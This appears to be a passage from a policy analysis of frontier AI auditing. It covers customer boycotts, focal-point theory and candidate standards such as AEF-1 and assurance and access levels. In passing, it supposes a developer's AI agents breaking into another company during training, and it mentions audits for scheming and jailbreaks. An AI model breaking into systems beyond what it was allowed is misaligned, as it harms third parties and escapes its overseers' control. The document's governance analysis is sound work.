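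Hadfield and Weingast's model assumes that A can name a suitable R, and they leave how to select one to later work. For AI, that selection is most of the difficulty, because several auditors and draft standards could fill the role, and sanctioners may settle on the most prominent one even if another is better. The choice affects p directly, because a customer who doesn't know which verdict the others will follow has little reason to expect them to join a boycott based on any particular one.

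The seller has no part in the choice either. Hadfield and Weingast assume that wrongdoing is unlikely enough for buyers to purchase without any threat of punishment, so the seller gains nothing from a common logic. If the chance of wrongdoing in the worked example were above 30%, buyers would stop buying unless something deterred the seller. The seller might then welcome a credible threat against itself, because it would otherwise have no customers. Developers whose customers are nervous may therefore support real sanctions, but they would presumably prefer a lenient R.

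### Experiments on coordinated punishment

Hadfield and Weingast note that, in experiments across several cultures, people will pay to punish wrongdoers even when they gain nothing material from it. That could make boycotts easier to start than in the model, where buyers are entirely selfish. But willingness to punish isn't enough if the punishment requires several people to act together.

The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui have studied this in the laboratory. A leader decides whether to take money from one subordinate, the victim, and share some of it with another, the beneficiary. The subordinates can defeat the leader if both resist, but resisting is costly. The beneficiary has the harder decision, because it has to give up its share to help someone else. A large customer that gets a powerful model early because the developer skipped some tests would be in much the same position.

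Cason and Mui (2014), in *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, found that repeated play was far from sufficient to deter leaders and that communication between the subordinates was critical. The beneficiary's message about what it intended to do mattered most, even though it wasn't binding. In the model, such a message raises the victim's estimate of p.

The kind of communication also matters. Cason and Mui (2015) studied free-form communication in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*. Joint resistance succeeded 58% of the time once they had loosened the experiment's restrictions, up from 15%. Even so, about two in five attempts failed, although only two people had to coordinate.

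Most sanctioners of AI developers are organisations, which might be more calculating than individuals. In another experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each player with a group. The groups resisted as often as individuals did, leaders exploited them just as often, and communication again helped to deter the leaders. But these were small groups in a laboratory, presumably playing for small sums, so a procurement department may behave differently.

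These results suggest that customers and insurers would punish more effectively if they could tell each other what they planned to do. They may not be free to, since competition law in many countries restricts agreements among rival firms to boycott a supplier. A public verdict could partly replace such an agreement, because everyone would see it and could respond separately. The experiments don't test this, because the players could all see what the leader had taken and from whom, so they didn't need a common logic to judge whether it was wrong.

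Simulations with AI agents come closer to testing the role of a classifying institution. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes an agent in a simulated community where an institution declares which actions are acceptable. The agent considers whether the institution or the community would criticise an action. In one experiment, the other agents ignored the only institution, and as their number grew, the agent learned to disobey it too. Developers might likewise learn to disregard an auditor whose verdicts customers ignore, however good the auditor's reasoning is.

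Sanctions also teach outsiders what the rules are. *NormGym* (2026) is a test environment that places a newcomer in a community that follows one of 50 unstated norms, such as who may enter a place or how to share a scarce resource. It takes its definition of a norm from Hadfield and Weingast. The newcomer can learn a little from watching others comply, but a sanction is direct evidence that the community forbids something. Other developers could learn in the same way if customers visibly dropped one developer over an auditor's finding and made their reason clear. It therefore matters that A announces R when it begins its boycott.

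Some AI agents are poor at decentralised punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a human experiment with AI agents, in which players contribute to a common pot with and without the option of punishing each other. Punishment sustains cooperation among people in such games, but among the AI agents it slightly reduced contributions and brought no gain at any model size tested. At several sizes, the agents punished higher contributors more than lower ones. These results depend on software that converted the agents' free-text punishments into numbers.

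Agents that write their own rules may not think of punishing each other. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), AI agents deliberated about the rules of their society in 30 runs across three environments. In one environment, an agent could spend one token to take three from another. None of the 30 groups proposed that agents punish each other at their own expense. They proposed many penalties, but left the simulation or an overseer to impose them. Rules found by an evolutionary search did include punishment by peers.

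The two simulations show that the option to punish is not enough to produce useful punishment. The agents in one study punished the wrong players, and those in the other waited for an authority to punish for them. No such authority exists yet in frontier AI. Neither simulation is good evidence about how a hospital or a pension fund would behave. The contribution study reports the perverse pattern in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, and a purchasing manager has reasons to act that a simulated player lacks.

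## What makes one standard or auditor a focal point

Customers who want to punish a developer together have to act on the same verdict, but Hadfield and Weingast's model of a boycott doesn't explain how they would settle on one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can settle on the same choice without conferring. He asked people where in New York City they would go to meet someone if they had no way to arrange a place with that person. A majority chose Grand Central Station.

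Many of the people he asked were students at Yale, where he taught. In an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he recalled that a large share of them named the information desk, under the clock. He attributed this to a background that most male students in New England shared in the 1950s. People arriving in New York by air might well have chosen somewhere else.

In another of Schelling's examples, two parachutists land some distance apart with the same map and have to find each other. If the map shows many houses but only one bridge, they should both go to the bridge. Some of the houses may be closer, but neither parachutist would know which one the other had chosen.

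A focal point is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. They usually expect this because the option is salient. An option is salient to a group when its members readily notice something that sets it apart, such as being unique, famous or first on a list. It doesn't have to be the best option. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes Schelling's remark that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key".

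Focal points can also matter when people can talk to each other. In Schelling's example, a retreating army reaches a river, and both sides may expect it to make its stand there because there is no other obvious place to stop. The same could be true of negotiations over a pass criterion. Anthropic's early-warning threshold, two years of progress in one year, would be easier to defend than a multiple of 1.7, since a negotiator who accepted 1.7 would have no obvious reason to refuse 1.8.

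### Popularity and common knowledge

An auditor can be widely preferred without being a focal point. For example, ten insurers might all want to rely on the same auditor. Eight of them may privately think a small non-profit does the best work, but if each of the ten expects the others to rely on a large accounting firm, all ten will choose that firm.

Telling each insurer in confidence that the others prefer the non-profit may not be enough to make them switch. Each may think the others haven't been told about one another's preferences, and so expect them to stay with the accounting firm. A second confidential letter could say that everyone was told, but each insurer could then doubt that the others had received that letter. If the insurers all announce their preferences in the same room, the preferences become common knowledge and these doubts are removed.

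Real people don't reason through an endless chain of such steps, and they can coordinate with less than perfect common knowledge. How confident they need to be in what the others will do depends on what they stand to gain or lose.

### A game with two standards

Two large customers, A and B, must each decide which of two standards, S and T, to hold a developer to. They can put effective pressure on the developer only if they choose the same one. A prefers S, perhaps because it is stricter about data leaks, and B prefers T. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

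| | B chooses S | B chooses T |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses S** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses T** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matches are equilibria, since neither customer would gain by switching alone. If each chose its own favourite standard, or each chose the other's, they would not match and both would get nothing.

In a third equilibrium, both A and B choose at random. B is willing to randomise only if S and T give it the same expected payoff. If A chooses S with probability p, B expects 2p from S and 3(1 − p) from T, which are equal when p is 0.6. By the same reasoning, B chooses S with probability 0.4. They therefore match on S 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and on T another 24% (0.4 × 0.6), or 48% in all. Each expects a payoff of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

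Now suppose S is a focal point, so A gets 3 and B gets 2. B would have preferred T, but 2 is still much better than 1.2. Schelling thought people in B's position would go along with a focal point that disadvantaged them because they would see that everyone expected them to.

However, S is the better choice for B only if B thinks A is more than 60% likely to choose it, while A needs to think B is just over 40% likely to do so. Promoters of S should therefore focus most on convincing the customers who prefer T.

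Each customer also has a reason to campaign for its preferred standard, since it gets an extra payoff of 1 if that standard becomes focal. If they campaign equally hard, they may end up with two well-known standards and no focal point.

### How people find focal points

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) studies games in which players gain only by matching. Its method compares two groups. Participants in one group pick any item from a list, then guess what another person picked. Those in the other group try to choose the same item as a partner. If the choices of people trying to match are much the same as the guesses, they are probably just following whatever they think comes to mind first. If the two differ, the people trying to match may be looking for a rule that both partners could follow, such as "choose the odd one out".

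People trying to match each other's choices seem to pick sometimes the most famous option and sometimes the one that differs from the rest. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes a 2010 experiment by Mehta and three colleagues that used lists of European cities. Dutch participants had a list with Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid and the much less famous Mannheim. Only 17% guessed that someone else had picked Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they were trying to match. English participants had a list with Paris, Berlin, Prague, Rome and Calais. 51% guessed that someone else had picked Paris, and 61% chose it when they were trying to match. The English participants seem to have relied on fame, while the Dutch seem to have looked for the exception.

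Anyone who wants an auditor to become a focal point therefore has to consider who would think of it first. METR may be the obvious choice for AI researchers, who read its work, while a hospital's purchasing department might have heard only of Accenture. Everyone within each group could choose the same auditor, and the two groups could still choose different ones.

### What a small conflict of interest does

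Unlike the players in those experiments, auditors and customers usually care which option they match on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested how much this matters. The *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* reproduces the instructions. Students in a class played once with an anonymous classmate, and each chose X or Y. In the symmetric game, both players received $5 if they matched and nothing otherwise. In the asymmetric game, matching on X paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 $6, while matching on Y paid Player 1 $6 and Player 2 $5.

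With equal payoffs, 76% of the players chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time. With the one-dollar difference, only 33% of Player 1s chose X, compared with 61% of Player 2s. Most people in both roles chose the match that paid them more, and the match rate fell to 46%, slightly below the 49.6% expected if they had randomised according to the mixed equilibrium.

*Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) tested whether players might take more care when more money is at stake, using 288 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student played once, by putting a piece of paper marked A or B into an envelope. The match rates below are the probabilities that two randomly drawn players would make the same choice.

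| Experiment | Payoffs for a match | Match rate, equal payoffs | Match rate, unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues | $5 each, or $5 and $6 | 64% | 46% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, low stakes | £0.50 each, or £0.50 and £0.60 | 75% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, medium stakes | £5 each, or £5 and £6 | 72% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, high stakes | £15 each, or £15 and £18 | 96% | 50% |

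Higher stakes helped players coordinate only when they had the same interests. Unlike most of the American students, the students with unequal payoffs didn't consistently choose the larger sum, and their choices looked like coin tosses. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that a conflict of interest may make people think more individually and stop noticing the label, or make them doubt that their partner will act on it.

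This is a problem for a shared auditing method. Each auditor has its own method, staff who know that method, and past results it would like to keep comparable with new ones. Auditors also have different funders. If a foundation paid for one auditor's test suite and a government paid for another's, each auditor might lose some support by adopting its rival's. The experiments suggest that even small losses from switching could stop auditors from converging on the more prominent method, although all of them would gain from sharing one. Stressing how much is at stake may not help either.

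The laboratory result probably exaggerates the difficulty, though. The letter A is a weaker focal point than a standard that everyone in a field has read. The students couldn't talk, had no history together and played only once, while auditors meet often and can return to the question. Auditors could also reduce the conflict before trying to settle it. For example, a funder could pay the cost of switching, or each auditor could report results under both the shared method and its own.

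### Law as a focal point

Richard McAdams, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used Schelling's idea to explain how law can change behaviour even when nobody enforces it. His theory, which he set out at length in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), has roughly these steps:

1. In many disputes the parties have opposed interests but also want to avoid some outcome that is bad for both. Two drivers who meet at a crossroads would each like to go first, but neither wants a collision.
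2. Such situations have more than one equilibrium. Either driver could yield, and each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
3. A message that singles out one equilibrium can change these expectations if it is public and salient enough.
4. Law often supplies such a message, because people know about it and it stands out from other opinions on how to behave.
5. Law can therefore change what people do through their expectations of each other, separately from any fear of punishment or respect for the law.

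The argument is convincing for crossroads. A driver who sees that the other road has a stop sign will usually go first, even with no police in sight, because the other driver expects to wait and there is nothing to gain by stopping. Drivers may also follow a bystander who directs traffic when the lights fail, even though the bystander has no legal power.

For AI audits, steps 3 and 4 require a message that singles out one option. The White House Accord was prominent, but it names no common auditor or testing method, so customers who wanted to match each other's choices could not do so by following it. A much less prominent document that named one pass criterion could be a better focal point.

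Gillian Hadfield's objection applies to Step 1. Hadfield, who co-wrote the boycott model, argues that coordination alone does not give people a reason to punish. A driver who follows the stop sign avoids a collision, but a customer who follows an auditor's verdict has to give up a useful product. Even if every customer knew which standard the others regarded as *the* standard, each could still prefer to keep buying. The game with S and T excludes this possibility because it assumes that the customers want to act and only have to choose a standard.

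The disagreement is clearer if customers can also choose to do nothing. Suppose each of two customers loses 20 by joining a boycott, and the boycott deters the developer only if both join. If deterrence is worth 50 to each, a joint boycott leaves each of them 30 better off, while a customer who boycotts alone loses 20. Each should join if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to. A focal point could decide the outcome by raising that estimate from, say, 20% to 70%. But if deterrence is worth only 15 to each, a joint boycott leaves each of them 5 worse off, so they will keep buying however well known the standard is.

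McAdams (2017) responded to critics of his theory in *Reply to Commentators*. The theory is consistent with one answer to Hadfield's objection, which is that punishment can be a coordination problem too. When customers would all gain from deterrence but none can achieve it alone, they need to agree on when to punish, and they can use a law or verdict as the signal. This is a good answer for cases like the first one, where deterrence is worth 50. It doesn't help with the second, because a focal point can only help people choose among equilibria that already exist.

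Hadfield's and McAdams's theories are therefore more complementary than that objection suggests. Hadfield and Weingast explain why a customer might gain from punishing, but not how customers choose a common logic, which McAdams's theory explains while assuming the gain. Neither theory gives customers a reason to punish a developer for endangering strangers, so that reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as a law, a payment or their own conscience.

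### Other reasons to follow a verdict

Customers who act on an auditor's verdict aren't necessarily treating it as a focal point. The evidence may have persuaded them, they may accept the auditor's authority, or someone may be paying them. These influences look alike from outside, but different events would end them:

| Why a customer acts on a verdict | What would end the influence |
|---|---|
| Focal point | Learning that other customers will ignore the verdict |
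| Persuasion by evidence | Learning that the evidence was wrong |
| Obedience to authority | No longer accepting the auditor's right to decide |
| Payment | Losing the reward, or no longer facing the penalty |

A focal point changes what a customer expects other customers to do, which is different from persuading it of something about the developer. A hospital that read METR's findings in confidence could become convinced that a developer's monitoring was poor without learning anything about whether other hospitals would act. A hospital could also think a published verdict was badly argued and still act on it because it expected everyone else to.

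Authority doesn't depend on the quality of the argument either, but it can influence one organization even when others don't go along. A civil servant who must follow a procurement rule will follow it even if no other department does. An insurer that offers a hospital a lower premium for using approved models gives it a reason to switch, regardless of the evidence or what other hospitals do.

Most real influence combines persuasion, authority and coordination. A court's ruling against a developer could persuade customers by its reasoning, bind the parties by its authority, and lead everyone else to expect that others will now treat certain conduct as wrongful. Researchers could separate these effects by giving some customers a verdict privately and others the same verdict publicly, then asking both groups what they believe about the developer and what they expect other customers to do. If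 publicity changed customers' expectations and purchases but not their beliefs about the developer, the verdict would be working as a focal point.

### Two rival standards of equal fame

If two standards are equally famous, customers can't use fame to choose between them. They might instead choose a third standard because it is the only one that belongs to neither camp. Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested something similar with business students in San Diego, who each received $5 if they chose the same item as a partner. Every list had two American presidents and one Chinese city, so the city was the odd one out.

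| Options | Share choosing the city | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 47% |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 58% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 33% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 34% |

Players who chose at random would match a third of the time. With two obscure presidents, most students saw that the city was different and chose it. With two famous presidents, they matched no more often than chance. They spread their choices over all three options when the city was Shanghai, and mostly divided between the presidents when it was Tianjin. Yet 80% of another group chose Tianjin from the list with Lincoln and Washington when asked to find the item that was different. So people could easily see the odd one out, but they didn't think of using it to match their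 partners or didn't trust their partners to do the same.

A neutral third standard may therefore fail if two famous ones already exist, even if everyone can see that it is neutral. Its sponsors would have to tell customers publicly that neutrality is the reason to choose it. The Dutch participants who chose Mannheim show that people sometimes work this out for themselves, but relying on that would be risky.

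### A famous standard that is silent

Suppose everyone accepts one standard, but it covers only finished models. If a developer's agents break into another company during training, customers know which document to consult but still have to guess how other customers will read it. Some might extend its principles to training, and others might conclude that the developer broke no rule.

The second reading has an advantage, because anyone can check that the standard contains no rule about training, whereas there may be several ways to extend the standard to cover it. A famous standard could lead customers to coordinate on doing nothing, when without it they might at least have looked for another basis for acting.

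An auditor could fill the gap by ruling on the case. Customers might follow the ruling because the standard gave the auditor the right to interpret it, in which case the auditor would be exercising authority, or because this was the auditor everybody watched, which would make the auditor the focal point. Either way, the standard's fame would explain their choice only by having drawn attention to the auditor.

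### A standard that everyone knows is flawed

A flawed standard can remain a focal point even when no one finds it convincing anymore. METR's standard scoring rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, a figure that METR does not consider robust. Two customers who needed a common number could still use it, because each would expect the other to use the standard rule.

The same reasoning can keep customers on an inferior standard. Suppose matching on the flawed standard S is worth 1 to each of two customers, matching on the better standard T is worth 2, and failing to match is worth 0. A customer who thinks the other is 80% likely to stay with S expects 0.8 from S and only 0.4 from T. It will stay with S unless it thinks the chance that the other will switch is more than one in three. Both customers could therefore stay with S even if each prefers T and knows that the other does too.

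A standard can't serve as a focal point if customers do worse by acting on it together than by not acting at all, even if each expects the others to follow it. For example, if a standard condemned careful and careless developers alike, boycotts based on it would deter nobody, and customers would do better to keep buying.

It also matters whether customers know that others have noticed the flaw. A customer that thinks it is the only one to notice will expect the others to carry on as before. Once the flaw is common knowledge, each may wonder whether the others are about to leave, but they could still choose different replacements if they don't know which one the others will pick. They could avoid this if a body they all watch named the replacement and the date of the change, as governments do when a country switches the side of the road it drives on.

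## Standards that auditors could share

Several groups have published standards that auditors of frontier AI could share. Nearly all are operating standards, and very few contain a pass criterion, so auditors who follow the same standard could still reach opposite verdicts.

### AEF-1

AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI, written largely by auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) among the other founding members. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits Conrad Stosz of Transluce as AEF-1's lead author, and his co-authors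 include staff of METR, SecureBio and AVERI.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what AEF-1 requires for a credible evaluation:

- The auditor can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- It has enough computing power to explore and to repeat its tests.
- It has enough time for a thorough assessment.
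- It decides on the scope and methods, and on how to present the results.

The developer must also have no organisational or financial control over the auditor, and the auditor must disclose its methods and conflicts of interest. The auditor can use a checklist to record whether the conditions held.

AEF-1 leaves room for judgment by using words like "sufficient". Its access condition requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard doesn't settle when an auditor needs each kind of access. Two auditors could both report sufficient access even if one had seen much more than the other.

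Adan and colleagues observe that AEF-1 also presupposes an evaluator who already has access. A developer that admits no auditors can't do badly on the checklist, because it is only filled in when there is an evaluation.

Transluce, METR and SecureBio have all used AEF-1, and METR included the checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. But all three are founding members of the Forum, so their use of AEF-1 is weak evidence that an outsider such as Accenture would accept the same conditions. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, has endorsed key provisions. Its endorsement is stronger evidence because the Office did not write them.

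The checklist is useful mainly because it shows whether two verdicts are comparable. For example, SecureBio disclosed that it had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra. If another auditor had tested the same model for a month and got different results, the difference in testing time would be one good explanation, though the disclosure is not evidence of whether the model was safe.

Disclosing how an audit was done doesn't alone let readers check its verdict. METR published details of its process alongside its November assessment of Anthropic, but Infobae reports that METR also admitted the assessment was not transparent about the evidence after Anthropic's redactions.

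### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1, at about 19 pages, ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest, while medical journal editors manage with a policy of about one page.

His best point is that the checklist's question about employment covers only current jobs. The question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the developer last month, or who is hoping for a job there, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals commonly deal with this by asking about a fixed period before submission, which is 48 months at *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

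This gap has already mattered in two evaluations. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't list his recent employment there. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is a named contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

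Bak-Coleman also cites METR's November assessment, in which METR answered no to the employment question although one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. This example is less damning than the other two because METR disclosed the conflict and took steps to limit it. The question didn't require METR to do either, so the example still supports his view that the question is too narrow.

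AEF-1 does have a broader rule in Section 2.4, which, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A pending job offer is plainly a potential conflict, so an auditor who did not disclose one would break this rule even if every answer on the checklist were true. The fault is therefore in the checklist's specific questions, but it is still serious because people who fill in a form tend to answer only the questions on it.

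He also objects that Section 2.2 rules out control only by "the system provider", meaning the company under evaluation. Under that wording, OpenAI could control an auditor that assesses Anthropic, although the auditor would have to disclose any equity stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman concedes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, the risk would be excessive harshness rather than the usual leniency, since a rival gains from a harsh verdict. AI auditors could copy the rule used by two American heart associations, which let experts with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that product affects.

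He also objects that the rules on family are too weak. In his hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and then sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal this. He adds that AEF-1 can't stop an auditor from being lenient with a developer in the hope of being invited back, and that donors to auditors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

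AEF-1's defenders could reasonably answer that it sets minimum conditions, and that banning recent employees would exclude many of the people who understand these systems. That is a good argument against a ban but not against disclosure, which would add one question to the checklist about employment in the previous four years.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed stricter rules than AEF-1's, recommending cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Stosz and three others who wrote AEF-1 are listed as authors, though being listed doesn't mean that they endorse every claim.

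### The letter on embedded evaluators

The Forum turned to embedded assessors in its open letter of 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to let outsiders work inside Anthropic. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

1. Frontier developers do not own or govern the auditor, have no other significant business with it, and do not make any reward depend on its findings.
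2. Each developer embeds several auditing organisations across the main areas of risk, and encourages them to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of employees.
3. Auditors publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. The developer can redact only for limited reasons and within a limited time.
4. Auditors have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
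5. Auditors get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk to relevant staff one on one.

More than 200 people have signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't bind their employers.

Developers' arrangements since then meet some of these conditions. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to meeting the fifth, because METR's staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture seems to violate the first, because Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's tools. OpenAI chose four organisations with different specialities, as the second condition recommends, but none of them has the access described in the fifth.

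Apollo's terms at OpenAI partly match the letter's demands. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo as saying that it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess, which is close to the transparency the letter demands. But Apollo's restricted contact with employees falls well short of the candid one-on-one communication the letter asks for.

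Of the letter's requests, the one to share differences bears most directly on agreement. METR has already published one such difference with a developer, writing that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Differences between two auditors are harder to produce, and the second condition may even make them less likely, since auditors who each cover a different risk have no conflicting conclusions to share. The letter would reveal more disagreement if it also asked that at least two auditors answer some of the same questions separately.

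OpenAI said in November that no standards for embedded evaluations exist, WXPR reported. This is true in a narrow sense. The Forum wrote AEF-1 for outside evaluations in general, nine months before Amodei's pledge, and the signatories of the September letter themselves wanted somebody to standardise and enforce the letter's conditions. But AEF-1's rules on control, time, autonomy and disclosure make as much sense inside a company as outside it. Two of OpenAI's four assessors, METR and Transluce, helped found the Forum. OpenAI could at least have published which of AEF-1's conditions its agreements met.

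### Levels of assurance and access

An auditor who has read a developer's internal records can support stronger conclusions than one who has only tested the finished model. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Brundage, the lead author, formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, which launched in the same month as the paper, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

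At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and assesses risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's access to Anthropic in the autumn, which included staff interviews and scores for unreleased models, looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1.

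AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to assume even less. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any materially significant deception by the developer. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so no auditor can rule out such deception.

These levels help to interpret conflicting verdicts. If a developer passes at AAL-1 and fails at AAL-2, the first auditor may have made no mistake, because it may have accepted a statement that the second could check. An assurance level measures how well an auditor supports its conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. A developer can fail an AAL-2 audit, so advertising an "AAL-2 audit" without giving the result would tell customers very little.

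Under the proposal, auditors would also state the assumptions behind their findings, and a finding would lapse automatically when a key assumption stopped holding. Customers would then be less likely to mistake an outdated verdict for a disagreement with a newer one.

Charnock and colleagues propose a separate scale for access alone. It is meant for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code allows three interpretations of that word, and they match an access level to each:

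| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching term in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
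| AL3 | White-box: examine the internals fully and retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

The matching is their own interpretation, not the Commission's, and they expect it to change as practice improves. If they are right, two auditors could both have "appropriate" access under the Code even if one had AL1 access and the other AL3. Stating the access level would therefore show whether two auditors had comparable evidence, which calling the access appropriate would not.

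More access also changes which mistakes auditors make. An auditor who can only query a model is more likely to miss a dangerous capability, since retraining the model or examining its internals may reveal what ordinary prompts don't. More time can correct the opposite mistake, by letting the auditor rerun a test that made the model look more dangerous than it is. Yet Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

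### Scoring the auditors

The European Commission's AI Office wants to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the field they test and have the skills to assess systemic risk, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. The Office presented a draft of this approach at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report in October.

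The Office selected 20 organisations after a public call, and 19 attended. They liked the proposal overall but suggested clarifying parts of it, including the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

Such a score could make one auditor more credible than another before any dispute. If a highly rated auditor failed a model and a poorly rated one passed it, customers would have a reason to follow the first and could expect others to do the same. But two highly rated auditors could still disagree. The Commission's summary also mentions only influence from the developer under evaluation, so an auditor that depended on a rival developer might score well unless the detailed criteria cover that case.

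### Guidance on test methods

Government institutes have concentrated on how to run tests. In July 2026 their international network issued International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automatic marking, often by another AI model. It tells them to:

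- decide what they want to measure, and why, before they start;
- check that the test measures it, and that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard;
- use the same scoring criteria and the same graders for every model they compare;
- check automatic marking against human judgments on a representative sample;
- record every change to the prompts or the scoring, with the reason and the effect.

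The rule about prompts is looser than the rule about scoring. An auditor measuring what models can do may have to prompt each one differently, because a prompt that suits one may bring out little of another's ability. Two auditors could therefore follow the guidance, run the same test on the same model and still get different scores if one was better at prompting it.

This guidance would remove some of the differences in how auditors measure models, but it covers a small part of their work. It excludes tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of what models tend to do, and studies of how much a model helps people. That leaves out METR's time horizons, Apollo's search for scheming and AISI's jailbreaks. It also excludes how auditors interpret their measurements to reach a verdict.

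Even within its scope, two auditors could both score consistently and still disagree. If each applied its own rule about cheating to every model, their figures for the same model might be far apart, as METR's were for GPT-5.6 Sol.

UK AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations more comparable. It says the network has not settled other matters that would affect comparability, including which measures evaluators with limited money should prioritise, how much they should share about methods that could reveal dangerous capabilities, and how flexible a common report template should be.

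The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part. The network took from it three principles for designing tests: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. None of these principles defines an acceptable result. According to the AI Standards Hub, an international specification on the quality of AI systems also "does not state exact metrics and thresholds", because they vary with the nature of each system.

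*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what developers should disclose in model reports about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how the results influenced their decisions. It doesn't set a pass criterion, but it would require developers to show which one they used.

### How the candidates compare

The table compares the main candidate standards on five attributes that a common logic needs for separate customers to punish a developer together. "One answer" means that auditors applying the text would probably reach the same verdict about a developer. The last row shows a developer's own threshold for contrast.

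| Text | Type | One answer | Public | General | Stable | Open to outsiders' concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Operating standard | No | Yes | Any outside evaluation | Version 1 since December 2025 | Mostly auditors wrote it |
| Embedding letter, AI Evaluator Forum | Operating standard | No | Yes | All embedded work | Too new to tell | 200+ signatories, many of them researchers |
| Assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues | Operating standard | No | Yes | Whole company, four types of risk | A proposal | Authors include auditors, academics and an insurance firm |
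| Access levels, Charnock and colleagues | Operating standard | No | Yes | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Changes with practice | Drew on expert discussions |
| Evaluator scoring, European Commission | Operating standard | No | In part | Evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models | Still a proposal | Public call, 20 organisations selected |
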